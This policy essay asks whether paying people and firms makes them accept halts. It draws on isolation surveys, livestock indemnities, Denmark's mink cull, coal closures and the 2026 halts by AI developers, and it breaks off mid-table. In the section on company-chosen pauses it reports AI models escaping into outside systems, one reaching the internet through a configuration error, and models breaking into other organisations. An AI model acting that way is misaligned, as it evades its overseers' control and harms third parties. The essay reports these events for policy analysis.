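In early 2020 Israel told people who might have caught covid-19 to stay at home for two weeks. Bodas and Peleg (2020), in *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation*, asked adults in an online panel whether they would obey such an instruction, first if the state replaced their lost wages and then if it did not. They surveyed 563 people in the last week of February, when Israel had five confirmed cases, and a different 511 people in the third week of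 March, when it had 677. A follow-up, *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling as COVID-19 becomes a chronic threat*, reports the answers from January 2022.

| Survey | Would isolate if paid | Would isolate unpaid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 94% | Under 57% | At least 37 points |
| March 2020 | 95.5% | 71.4% | 24 points |
| January 2022 | 81% | 38% | 43 points |

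Payment made a large difference each time. It mattered least in March 2020, when people were more worried than in February and more of them trusted the health ministry. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 26% higher odds that a person would isolate without payment, and each extra point of worry with a similar increase. A government that people trust may therefore need to pay less.

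Most of the people swayed by the money had been undecided rather than set on refusing. In February 2020 about 11% said they would refuse to isolate without pay, while around a third answered "maybe" or "don't know". By January 2022 the share who would refuse without pay had risen to 29%, and 6% would refuse even if paid.

Some of this must be hardship, since people who live from one wage to the next can't afford two weeks at home without pay. In Bodas and Peleg's two samples combined, 37% of people with jobs would not commit to isolating unpaid, compared with 20% of the unemployed, who had no wages to lose. But people with above-average incomes were over-represented among the undecided, so hardship doesn't explain all of it.

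The main weakness is that the surveys recorded what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they stayed at home. The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the effect, because people heard an offer of money and then heard that it was gone. Only about a quarter of those invited took part, all online.

The question also didn't mention punishment. *Cross-Theoretical Compliance*, a study of the Israeli response, reports that breaking the restrictions Israel imposed that March was a crime, with fines of up to 5,000 shekels (about $1,500). Someone who answered "maybe" might have changed their answer after hearing about the fine. In February, 69% of respondents thought that criminal action against offenders would make people comply more, and 79% thought so in March.

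### Firms that stopped without payment

Firms have often obeyed orders to halt without any offer of money, as airlines did with the 737 MAX, German utilities did in 2011 and American gold mine owners did in 1942. Some AI companies also halted without compensation in 2026.

The airlines, utilities and mine owners could hardly have hidden a violation and would have faced heavy penalties for one. The airlines and utilities were also large enough to survive the loss for a while. An Israeli office worker who went out to work during her two weeks at home had a fair chance of going unnoticed, and she might have been unable to pay her rent if she stayed in.

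This record probably overstates firms' compliance. We know about these halts because they were easy to observe, and a firm that quietly carried on would not be recorded as an offender.

### What a farmer gains by keeping quiet

Livestock provide better evidence, because governments have paid farmers for diseased animals for more than a century and have counted the results. When a vet confirms a dangerous disease, the authorities usually kill the infected animals, often the whole herd, and compensate the owner. Teaching slides from Michigan State University justify payment on the grounds that it encourages farmers to join disease programmes beforehand, report outbreaks and cooperate afterwards, and that it is fair to people whose animals fell ill through no fault of their own.

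In the United States, the payment is normally based on the animal's market value and generally doesn't cover the profit a farmer loses during the months the barn stands empty.

Imagine a farmer with a flock worth 100 who suspects a disease. If she reports it, the government destroys the flock and pays her something. If she keeps quiet, she can sell the flock for 100, unless an inspector finds the disease first, in which case she loses everything and may also have to pay a fine. (The example ignores her conscience, her neighbours and the months of empty barns.)

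| Chance that an inspector finds out | Fine | What silence is worth to her | Payment that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 70 | More than 70 |
| 30% | 50 | 55 | More than 55 |
| 90% | 50 | −35 | None needed |

The last row resembles the position of an airline with a grounded aircraft. The first two are closer to that of a farmer whose animals don't yet look ill. Heavier fines reduce the payment the farmer needs, but only slightly when inspectors rarely catch anyone. In the second row, a fine of half the flock's value reduces the payment by only 15.

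### Higher payments and more sick sheep

Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep that takes months or years to cause symptoms. The US government tried to eradicate it between 1952 and 1992 by buying infected animals. A farmer who suspected that a ewe had scrapie could report her or send her to the slaughterhouse, and buyers often found it hard to tell whether she was infected.

*Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs* (Kuchler and Hamm, 2000) uses the history of this programme to test whether payment affected reporting. The government paid $25 for an ordinary sheep and $75 for one on a breed register, and kept these amounts fixed for more than twenty years while lamb prices rose and fell. In the mid-1970s it raised them to $40 and $90. At the end of the decade it switched to two-thirds of the animal's appraised value, up to $300 for a registered sheep. The reward for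 reporting relative to selling therefore changed a great deal over four decades.

Kuchler and Hamm divided the maximum payment by the price of slaughter lambs and compared the result with the number of confirmed cases in the following year. When the payment rose by 1% relative to lamb prices, confirmed cases rose by about 1.75% in the short run. The full effect, a 3.4% rise, took nearly two years.

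In some periods, when a farmer sold the government an infected sheep, the government also killed the rest of the farmer's flock and the flock the sheep had come from. The short-run response was slightly weaker in those periods, at about 1.55%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but its direction makes sense, because farmers had more reason to keep quiet if they expected to lose all their animals and the neighbour who had sold them the sheep to lose his too.

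Two periods in the programme fit this pattern. After the maximum payment more than tripled in the late 1970s, confirmed cases rose for over a decade. In the 1993 fiscal year the government offered to buy infected sheep one last time, and cases were more than double those of the year before or the year after. Apparently, many farmers had sheep that they suspected, or could have found if they had looked, and they came forward when it was their last chance to be paid.

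Higher payments could also have produced more cases by giving farmers a reason to let sheep become infected. Kuchler and Hamm think this unlikely for scrapie because scientists did not know how the disease spread, so farmers would have had to discover how to infect sheep and keep it secret. For a disease that farmers know how to spread, the same rise in reports would be much harder to interpret.

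The estimate rests on about forty yearly figures from one programme in one country, with no comparison group. It uses the price of lambs as a proxy for the value of a ewe because nobody kept consistent records of ewe prices. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

The programme also failed to eradicate scrapie. If it had been working, infected sheep would have become harder to find, and higher payments would have brought in fewer extra cases over time. Instead, farmers kept responding strongly to higher payments until the end. The payments may have been too low, or the disease may have survived in pens and pastures, where payments could not eliminate it.

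Similar reports exist from the epidemic of BSE (mad cow disease) in the 1990s, though only as opinions. Kuchler and Hamm cite a British scientist who said that farmers were under great pressure to hide cases because the government had cut its payments. They also cite a Portuguese official who said that farmers there had no reason to send a sick animal to slaughter because the government paid more for the animal than it was worth. Fraser, an economist at the University of Kent, cites Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode's history of American campaigns against animal disease, which argued that eradication required payments that gave farmers an incentive to take part.

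Payment can also discourage the authority from looking for problems. Until 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency had to compensate the owners of any pesticide it suspended in an emergency, and three pesticides left the market under this rule. Kuchler and Hamm point out that an agency that must pay has less reason to find hazards than one that collects fines, although nobody knows whether the rule prevented any suspensions.

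### Paying farms that keep getting infected

A payment high enough to make farmers report disease also makes disease less costly to them, so they may take less care to prevent it. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, treat prevention and reporting as two problems in sequence. Before an outbreak, the government can't see how careful the farmer is (moral hazard). After it, the farmer may know that the herd is sick when the government doesn't (adverse selection).

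Since 2022 the US Department of Agriculture has paid poultry farmers for birds it kills to stop bird flu, but not for birds the virus has already killed. The virus can wipe out a barn within days, so a farmer who delays reporting loses compensation for each bird that dies in the meantime. This encourages early reporting without raising the payment rate.

But some farms caught the virus more than once. By the end of 2024, the department had paid out well over $1 billion, including more than $200 million to these farms. Large farms already needed a biosecurity plan, a written set of precautions such as changing boots between barns and keeping out wild birds, but auditors had mostly checked the paperwork.

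In December 2024 the department issued a rule that ties later payments to an audit of the farm. A large commercial farm that has had bird flu can still bring in new birds without passing the audit, but it then gets no payment if the virus returns. Large farms near an infected one face a similar condition when they restock.

The rule doesn't affect the first payment, so it should do little to discourage a farmer from reporting a first outbreak. Its effect on reporting a second outbreak is less clear. A farmer who has failed the audit and then finds dead birds can no longer expect payment, and hers is the report the government most needs. Bird flu is difficult to hide for long, which limits the damage, but the problem would matter more with scrapie. It is also difficult to measure whether the audits reduce infections, because wild birds carry the virus and outbreaks rise and fall with their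 migration.

### Denmark's mink

On 4 November 2020 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers must kill all the mink in the country, at least 15 million animals, although the government had no legal power to order this. The mink had caught covid-19 and passed a mutated form of it back to people, and health officials feared that it might make the coming vaccines less effective. The government promised generous compensation, with a bonus for farmers who killed their animals quickly, and the police telephoned farmers to tell them to go ahead with the cull.

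The law allowed the government to order culls only on infected farms and others nearby. Within a week ministers admitted they had no power over healthy herds elsewhere, and on 18 November the agriculture minister resigned. In December, when nearly all the mink were dead, parliament authorized the cull and banned mink farming for the following year. In January 2021 the political parties agreed on compensation of up to about 19 billion kroner ($3 billion). It covered lost future income as well as the animals, far more than the usual payment for livestock. Of more than a thousand farms, only about a dozen applied for support to keep the option of starting again.

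Most farmers had obeyed quickly, but they also believed the order was binding, so this is poor evidence that payment made them comply. The case does show that payment could not make the order lawful or end the argument about it. An official commission reported in June 2022 that Frederiksen's statements at the press conference had been grossly misleading, although it did not find that she knew they were. Parliament reprimanded her, and a party that supported her government forced an early election. Her party gained votes, and she stayed in office.

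So the halt lost legitimacy with farmers and much of parliament, but the prime minister kept the support of voters. The compensation probably helped by removing the most sympathetic grievance, that the state had ruined thousands of families and left them with nothing. Voters had many other concerns by November 2022, though, so we can't isolate the effect of the money.

### Countries that paid to give up coal

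Coal offers a broader test of acceptance, because many governments have promised to close their coal power stations and some have also promised money. Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (*Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out but expensive if extended*, 2024) collected these promises by searching laws, budgets and government plans, and by asking experts what they had missed. They found 43 countries with a dated pledge to end coal power and 24 with a policy to compensate those who would lose by it, including South Africa, which has no closing date. The planned compensation totalled about $209 billion, with a range of $163 billion to $258 billion.

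Every country with both a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge had promised compensation. Nacke and colleagues define a large fleet as at least 20 gigawatts, and measure ambition by the carbon dioxide that early closure would avoid. In their regressions on 39 countries, which controlled for factors such as the size of the coal industry and the strength of the state, avoided emissions predicted the amount of compensation better than anything else. Compensation averaged about $37.50 per tonne avoided, though Nacke and colleagues advise some caution about this figure because there are so few countries.

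Excluding international deals where the division of funds was not yet settled, about 65% of the money was for regional development, 23% was for coal companies, and only 6% was for unemployment benefits and retraining. Germany promised more than €40 billion for coal, compared with the €2.43 billion it paid its nuclear operators. Some critics thought the coal companies got more than their plants were worth.

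Nacke and colleagues conclude that compensation is essential for large and rapid closures. The pattern fits that conclusion, but there are two other possible explanations. Governments may pay more when they close more because there are more losses to cover, whether or not anyone would have resisted. Or large coal industries may have the political strength to win payments that the closure didn't require. The study does not measure acceptance directly, so it can't show which explanation is right.

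The rule about large fleets also rests on only five countries: Germany, Poland, South Korea, Indonesia and Vietnam. In Indonesia and Vietnam, most of the money is only projected. Nacke and colleagues estimate about $98 billion for the two countries. Foreign governments had committed $16 billion of that, and the United States has since withdrawn from its agreements with both countries. Pledges to close in the 2040s are easier to accept than closures next year.

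Twenty countries, all with smaller coal fleets, made pledges without offering any compensation. Britain was one of them and closed its last coal power station in September 2024. The Netherlands paid for one early closure, but its courts rejected claims from the owners of two other plants. Countries can evidently close a modest coal industry without paying everyone who asks, particularly when cheaper power is already driving it out of business.

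### How Spanish mining towns voted

Bolet and colleagues come closer to showing a causal effect, though on a much smaller scale. In October 2018 Spain's new Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. About 1,700 workers would lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early, and younger ones would receive €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year worked, and retraining. The mining areas would also get money for new businesses and restoring the land. The package was worth €250 million over about eight years.

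A general election followed in April 2019. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compares the Socialist vote in 108 mining municipalities with the vote in 416 others in the same three provinces. Its difference-in-differences method measures how much more the vote changed in the mining municipalities than in the others. The method assumes that the vote would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. The gap between them had been steady in the elections from 2008 to 2016, which supports that assumption.

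The Socialists' share rose in both groups, but by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining areas. That difference is small next to the party's 28.7% national share, but governments usually lose votes over local job losses. Bolet and colleagues cite a study which found that the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish towns after a local employer moved work abroad.

The payments to miners don't seem to explain the gain. If recipients were voting out of gratitude, the swing should have been larger where more residents were miners, but Bolet and colleagues found that it wasn't. The swing was about 1.8 points larger in Asturias, where a bigger share of miners belonged to unions, than in León and Teruel. The unions had helped negotiate the deal and held local meetings to explain it. Interviews with 11 negotiators and observers supported the view that the unions' role mattered, and suggested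 that investment in the wider area did too. But Asturias differs from the other two provinces in many ways besides union membership, so this part of the study is only suggestive.

The study can't show what would have happened if the government had closed the mines and paid nothing, because no group of towns experienced that. Payment, negotiation and investment came together. The election also took place before most of the closures and spending, so voters were judging a promise. The industry was weak and depended on subsidies that EU rules required Spain to withdraw from uncompetitive mines by the end of 2018, which made it easier for the government to look like the miners' ally.

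The closure did at least last, and coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*.

### When money makes people less willing

Offering money can also reduce acceptance. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people living near a proposed nuclear waste storage site in Switzerland whether they would accept it. Just over half said yes, but only about a quarter did when asked again with an offer of several thousand francs a year for each resident. Some people who had seen accepting the site as a civic duty now seemed to see the offer as a bribe, and others may have concluded that the site was more dangerous than they had thought.

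That was also a survey of intentions, and accepting a new danger is different from giving up an income. Money paid to a miner who loses his job replaces an obvious loss, so it looks less like an inducement. Still, the survey's result fits research that Bolet and colleagues cite, which finds that people regard benefits for a whole community as more appropriate, and less like bribes, than cash.

Payments to AI developers could run into an unusual form of this problem. The voters whose approval the government needs would get none of the money, and would see it go to some of the richest companies in the world for not building something the government itself had called dangerous.

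### Where payment would matter most

Payment probably has its strongest effect on early reporting. The scrapie programme is the only case here in which researchers could track behaviour over many years as the payment changed, and reporting changed more than proportionally. This also makes sense in theory, because a regulator can hardly punish someone for hiding a problem it doesn't know about. An AI developer that runs its own safety tests is in a similar position to the sheep farmer, at least until outsiders run the tests too. If a bad result would stop its work while competitors carried on, the developer would have a reason to test less or to interpret the result generously. I would expect an offer to cover some of that loss to bring out more bad results, but nobody has tried it. The sums are also hard to compare. A farmer could look up the price of a lamb, but a developer that thinks its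 next model might dominate the market may expect to lose far more by reporting than any government would pay.

How much compensation improves compliance depends mostly on who has to stop. The effect could be large for people and small firms that need the income to survive and could break the rules unseen, but it is probably small for a big company whose violation would be obvious and costly. Among AI developers, most of the benefit might therefore come from covering the running costs of those that would otherwise have to choose between cheating and bankruptcy.

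The evidence for payment is weakest on whether it makes people accept a halt. A modest effect is plausible when the losers helped to negotiate the deal and much of the money reaches their communities, as in Spain. But none of these studies isolates the effect of payment. The Swiss survey shows that money can offend people, and the Danish cull shows that it does not replace legal authority. In an AI pause, the closest equivalents to the Spanish miners would be the employees and the towns that depend on data centres, and a scheme that paid only the developers would leave them out.

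## Did AI companies need payment to halt in 2026?

AI companies halted several times in 2026, and nobody is known to have paid them for it. Anthropic withdrew two models in June because the US government ordered it to. OpenAI chose to stop some of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier work that summer. All of these halts were short, and the companies could keep selling other products during them.

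### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around one of the filters. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

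At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The order relied on export controls, the rules that limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

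On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company offered to give the government, in future, early access to new models, staff to work with official testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. So the only resources anyone promised in the affair were from the halted company to the government.

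### Who bore the loss

Anthropic does not appear to have asked for compensation, and there is no report that it received any or sued over the June order. It was already in court over a different dispute, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in March.

Anthropic has not published a figure for its loss either. Its prospectus, which it made public in October before a planned share sale, lists the June order among government actions that could hurt its business. The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* shows that the phrase refers to the earlier dispute, in which the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

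Losing all revenue for 19 days would have cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion, which is a rough upper limit on its loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, or $127 million a day, which fits the $16.3 billion for the whole first half in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The true loss must have been far smaller, because the models were three days old and customers could switch to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. If a tenth of revenue disappeared, which is only a guess, the loss was about $240 million.

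The shutdown could also have hurt Anthropic financially by putting off investors. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* described the planned share sale as an added pressure on the company. The forecasting firm FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. But Anthropic published its prospectus in October, and Mint reported that the sale could value it at $2 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. Growth slowed over the summer, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to models that users disliked and a strong rival from OpenAI. These figures give little evidence of lasting damage from the shutdown.

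Customers got little money back. Anthropic offered partial refunds to those who had upgraded their plan between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), which relays a Forbes report. Some American users complained that they had cancelled and received nothing. Buyers in the EU did better because the law there gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*.

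Existing subscribers got some relief in the form of extra access. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in paid plans until about 23 June. When the model came back, Anthropic included it only until 7 July, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly allowance, then extended this to 12 July after complaints, as reported in Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). A later extension ran to 19 July. Subscribers ended up with about 22 days of access instead of the 14 they had originally expected. Anthropic did not describe the extra days as compensation and may have had other reasons for them.

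Business customers had to find every tool that relied on the two models, move the work to another model, and check that the replacement met their legal obligations. Standard service agreements rarely cover government-ordered suspensions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so most customers probably paid for this work themselves. A firm that pays for Claude by the month has little bargaining power, unlike an airline with Boeing jets on order, but it can leave more easily.

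### Why Anthropic obeyed

Dario Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Anthropic's Fable 5 model voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic soon obeyed an order to withdraw it. Nobody offered money either time, so payment can't explain why the company complied the second time.

The most likely explanation is the law. Deliberately breaking US export controls is a crime, punishable by fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison for the people responsible. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, many abroad, and anyone with an account could have seen whether Fable 5 was still running.

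Obeying the order also cost Anthropic fairly little. All its other models stayed on sale, and Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding that it hoped to clear up quickly. A long fight with the government would have been awkward for a company about to sell shares. Rozenshtein suggests that the government also wanted a quick end, because a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

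Whether a promise of payment would have persuaded Anthropic to withdraw the model when officials first asked depends on why the company objected. Sacks accused it of putting sales of a consumer product ahead of safety, and if he was right, money might have helped. Anthropic said it objected because the evidence was weak: the flaws were minor, and its rivals' models could find them too. If that was the reason, it needed better evidence from the government, and money would not have helped. Both motives may have been at work, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

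### Why critics called the order illegitimate

Anthropic thought the process was unfair, partly because the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Many outsiders, including some with no particular sympathy for Anthropic, also thought the process was bad.

One complaint was that no company could have known the rule in advance, because the Commerce Department had published no standard for when it would restrict a model already on the market. It reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply and then settled the matter in private, which left the next company without guidance, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). OpenAI soon faced this problem when officials decided that its GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities and made it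 delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers, as Nolan reports.

Export controls were also an awkward legal tool. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible legal basis, probably a letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without the usual public consultation. But export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software that stays on American servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill that January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members doubted the existing law covered it.

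Critics also suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

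Others had little sympathy for Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said a firm that calls its product a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it eventually. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's response to the flaw had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The order also cut off foreign customers, some of whom had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports alarm among European politicians, including a French presidential candidate who warned that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

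None of these critics seems to have asked for Anthropic to be paid. The Atlantic Council article recommends published criteria, a written finding delivered to Congress within 48 hours, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. Paying Anthropic would not have resolved any of the complaints, much as compensation could not make Denmark's mink cull lawful.

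The article also warns that companies may stop sharing test results with the government if those results can trigger a shutdown. The sheep farmers who hid scrapie faced the same choice about whether to report a problem. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon reported the flaw and did not have to withdraw a model of its own, but the next developer to find a flaw may find it in its own product.

### Nvidia's unsold chips

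A year earlier, the US government had stopped much larger sales without paying compensation. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed its H20 chip for China to stay within existing export limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there.

Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips in stock and parts it had committed to buy, and eventually reported $4.5 billion. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. These sums overlap, since Nvidia would have recovered the cost of the chips by selling them. Its revenue for the first of those quarters was about $44 billion, so it could absorb the loss.

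Nvidia complied, and lobbied to get the market back. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export controls a failure and took his case to President Trump. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Here too the halted company offered the government something in order to resume. The agreement did Nvidia little good, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip and it sold very few.

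How much a company loses in a halt depends heavily on what it sells. Nvidia held a large stock of H20 chips made for one market, and the rule made much of it nearly worthless. Anthropic had no stock to write off and could switch Fable 5 back on after 19 days. The model could have lost value if rivals had moved ahead during the halt, but 19 days was too short for that to matter much.

### The pauses that companies chose

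OpenAI paused development in August for two reasons, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its models had escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be skilled enough at cyberattacks to reach the highest risk level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI had already pledged in those rules to pause development at that level until it had better controls.

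OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. The pause covered models it planned to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, so the pause can't have delayed its income by much.

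On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error, got onto the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

While training was paused, OpenAI used some of its chips to run teams of AI agents that tried to break out of its own systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Holding it back probably costs OpenAI more than the pauses did, because the company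 gives up sales of a finished model.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

No government or industry fund paid for any of these pauses. The companies and their investors absorbed the cost, which neither company has disclosed. Both companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose models break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, regulation and a ruined reputation, which may cost it more than a few weeks of lost training.

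### Why a longer halt could go differently

By early December 2026 hardly any of this was still in force. Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, a newer version of the same model, for less than its predecessor. OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier, although its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back in mid-November. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again.

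| Halt | Length | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 19 days | All access | Sales of older Claude models |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 14 days for approved US organisations | All access | Sales of older Claude models |
| Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | About three months before the promise of licences | Sales to China | Sales of other chips |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some training | Sales of existing products |
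| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Sales of existing products |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Outside cyber tests and riskier training | Sales and most other work |

These cases support the limited conclusion that rich companies will obey a clear legal order to halt, or pause voluntarily, without payment when the halt is short and leaves them other things to sell. A government that needs to stop one model for two weeks apparently doesn't have to agree on payment first.

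But we mostly see the pauses that companies could tolerate. OpenAI decided when its own pauses began and ended, and would presumably have chosen differently if each had set it back a year. The refusal to withdraw Fable 5 on request may be a better guide to what a company does when a voluntary halt threatens its most important product. Anthropic also treats slowing frontier AI development as something for the whole industry to do together, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus.

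An industry-wide halt lasting a year or more would remove most of what made these halts easy. The companies could not tell investors that work would resume in a few weeks, and the older models they were still allowed to sell would slowly become less attractive. They would still have to pay for computing power. They would therefore have much more reason to fight the order in court or in Congress, or to cheat in ways that outsiders could not check as easily as whether a model has been removed from a website.

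## What would it cost to compensate AI companies for a pause?

A six-month pause could cost the two leading AI developers almost nothing or nearly $80 billion, depending on what they have to stop. If they stop training new models but keep selling the ones they have, they may earn as much as before. If a government switches off their data centres, they would lose all their sales but still have to pay most of their bills.

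Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it would cost to compensate the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest to estimate for, because nearly all their income comes from AI. Google and Meta also train frontier models, but they earn most of their money from advertising and other businesses that a pause wouldn't affect.

### What the two companies earn

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unnamed sources told Axios in late September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was reportedly about $65 billion that summer. At those rates, six months without sales would cost the two companies about $67.5 billion in revenue, half of their combined $135 billion a year.

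The OpenAI figure was probably too high. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At the end of November its run rate was about $50 billion (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or nearly $68 billion a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Six months of sales would be $25 billion for OpenAI at its November rate and $33.9 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, about $59 billion in total.

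None of these run rates is audited. Anthropic's quarterly revenue is the most reliable number because it comes from a filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's comes from people who spoke anonymously about a call with investors.

The $59 billion estimate is also based on sales staying flat, and it is hard to know whether they would have. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, but its run rate then stayed flat for two months, and its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections. A government that had promised to replace the sales OpenAI expected would have paid about 25% too much.

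### Three ways to stop for six months

In a training pause, companies stop developing more capable models but keep selling their existing products. They lose no sales at first, but their training computers may sit idle. Anthropic spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how much of its computing goes to training, though IFP wants companies to disclose it. If half of Anthropic's quarterly spending goes to training, six months of idle training capacity would cost it $10 billion. If OpenAI, which spends more overall, had the same cost, the total would be $20 billion.

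A training pause could also reduce sales later, because AI models become outdated quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. By the end of a six-month pause, it would have no models that new. Some customers would leave if foreign developers carried on, but they would have nowhere better to go if every developer paused. If the two companies lost a quarter of their sales in the last three months of the pause, that would cost them roughly another $7 billion.

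It's unclear how fast foreign rivals would catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that freely downloadable models, such as those from the Chinese company Moonshot, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models and methods.

In a second scenario, the government also bans sales of the newest models. If it banned every model less than six months old, and no customer accepted an older one, the two companies would lose 80% of their sales, or about $47 billion (assuming that OpenAI depends on new models as much as Anthropic does). If half of that spending moved to older models, they would lose about $24 billion. Adding the cost of idle training computers brings the total to between $44 billion and $67 billion. A ban on only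 one or two models would cost much less.

The most expensive halt would be a shutdown of the data centres. The companies would lose all $59 billion of sales and $20 billion of training capacity, a total of $79 billion. They would save something on electricity and on commissions to cloud companies that resell their models. At third-quarter rates, the two companies would spend about $77 billion in six months, and if they could avoid a fifth of that, the loss would fall to around $64 billion.

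| What stops for six months | Sales lost | Idle training capacity | Total for the two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
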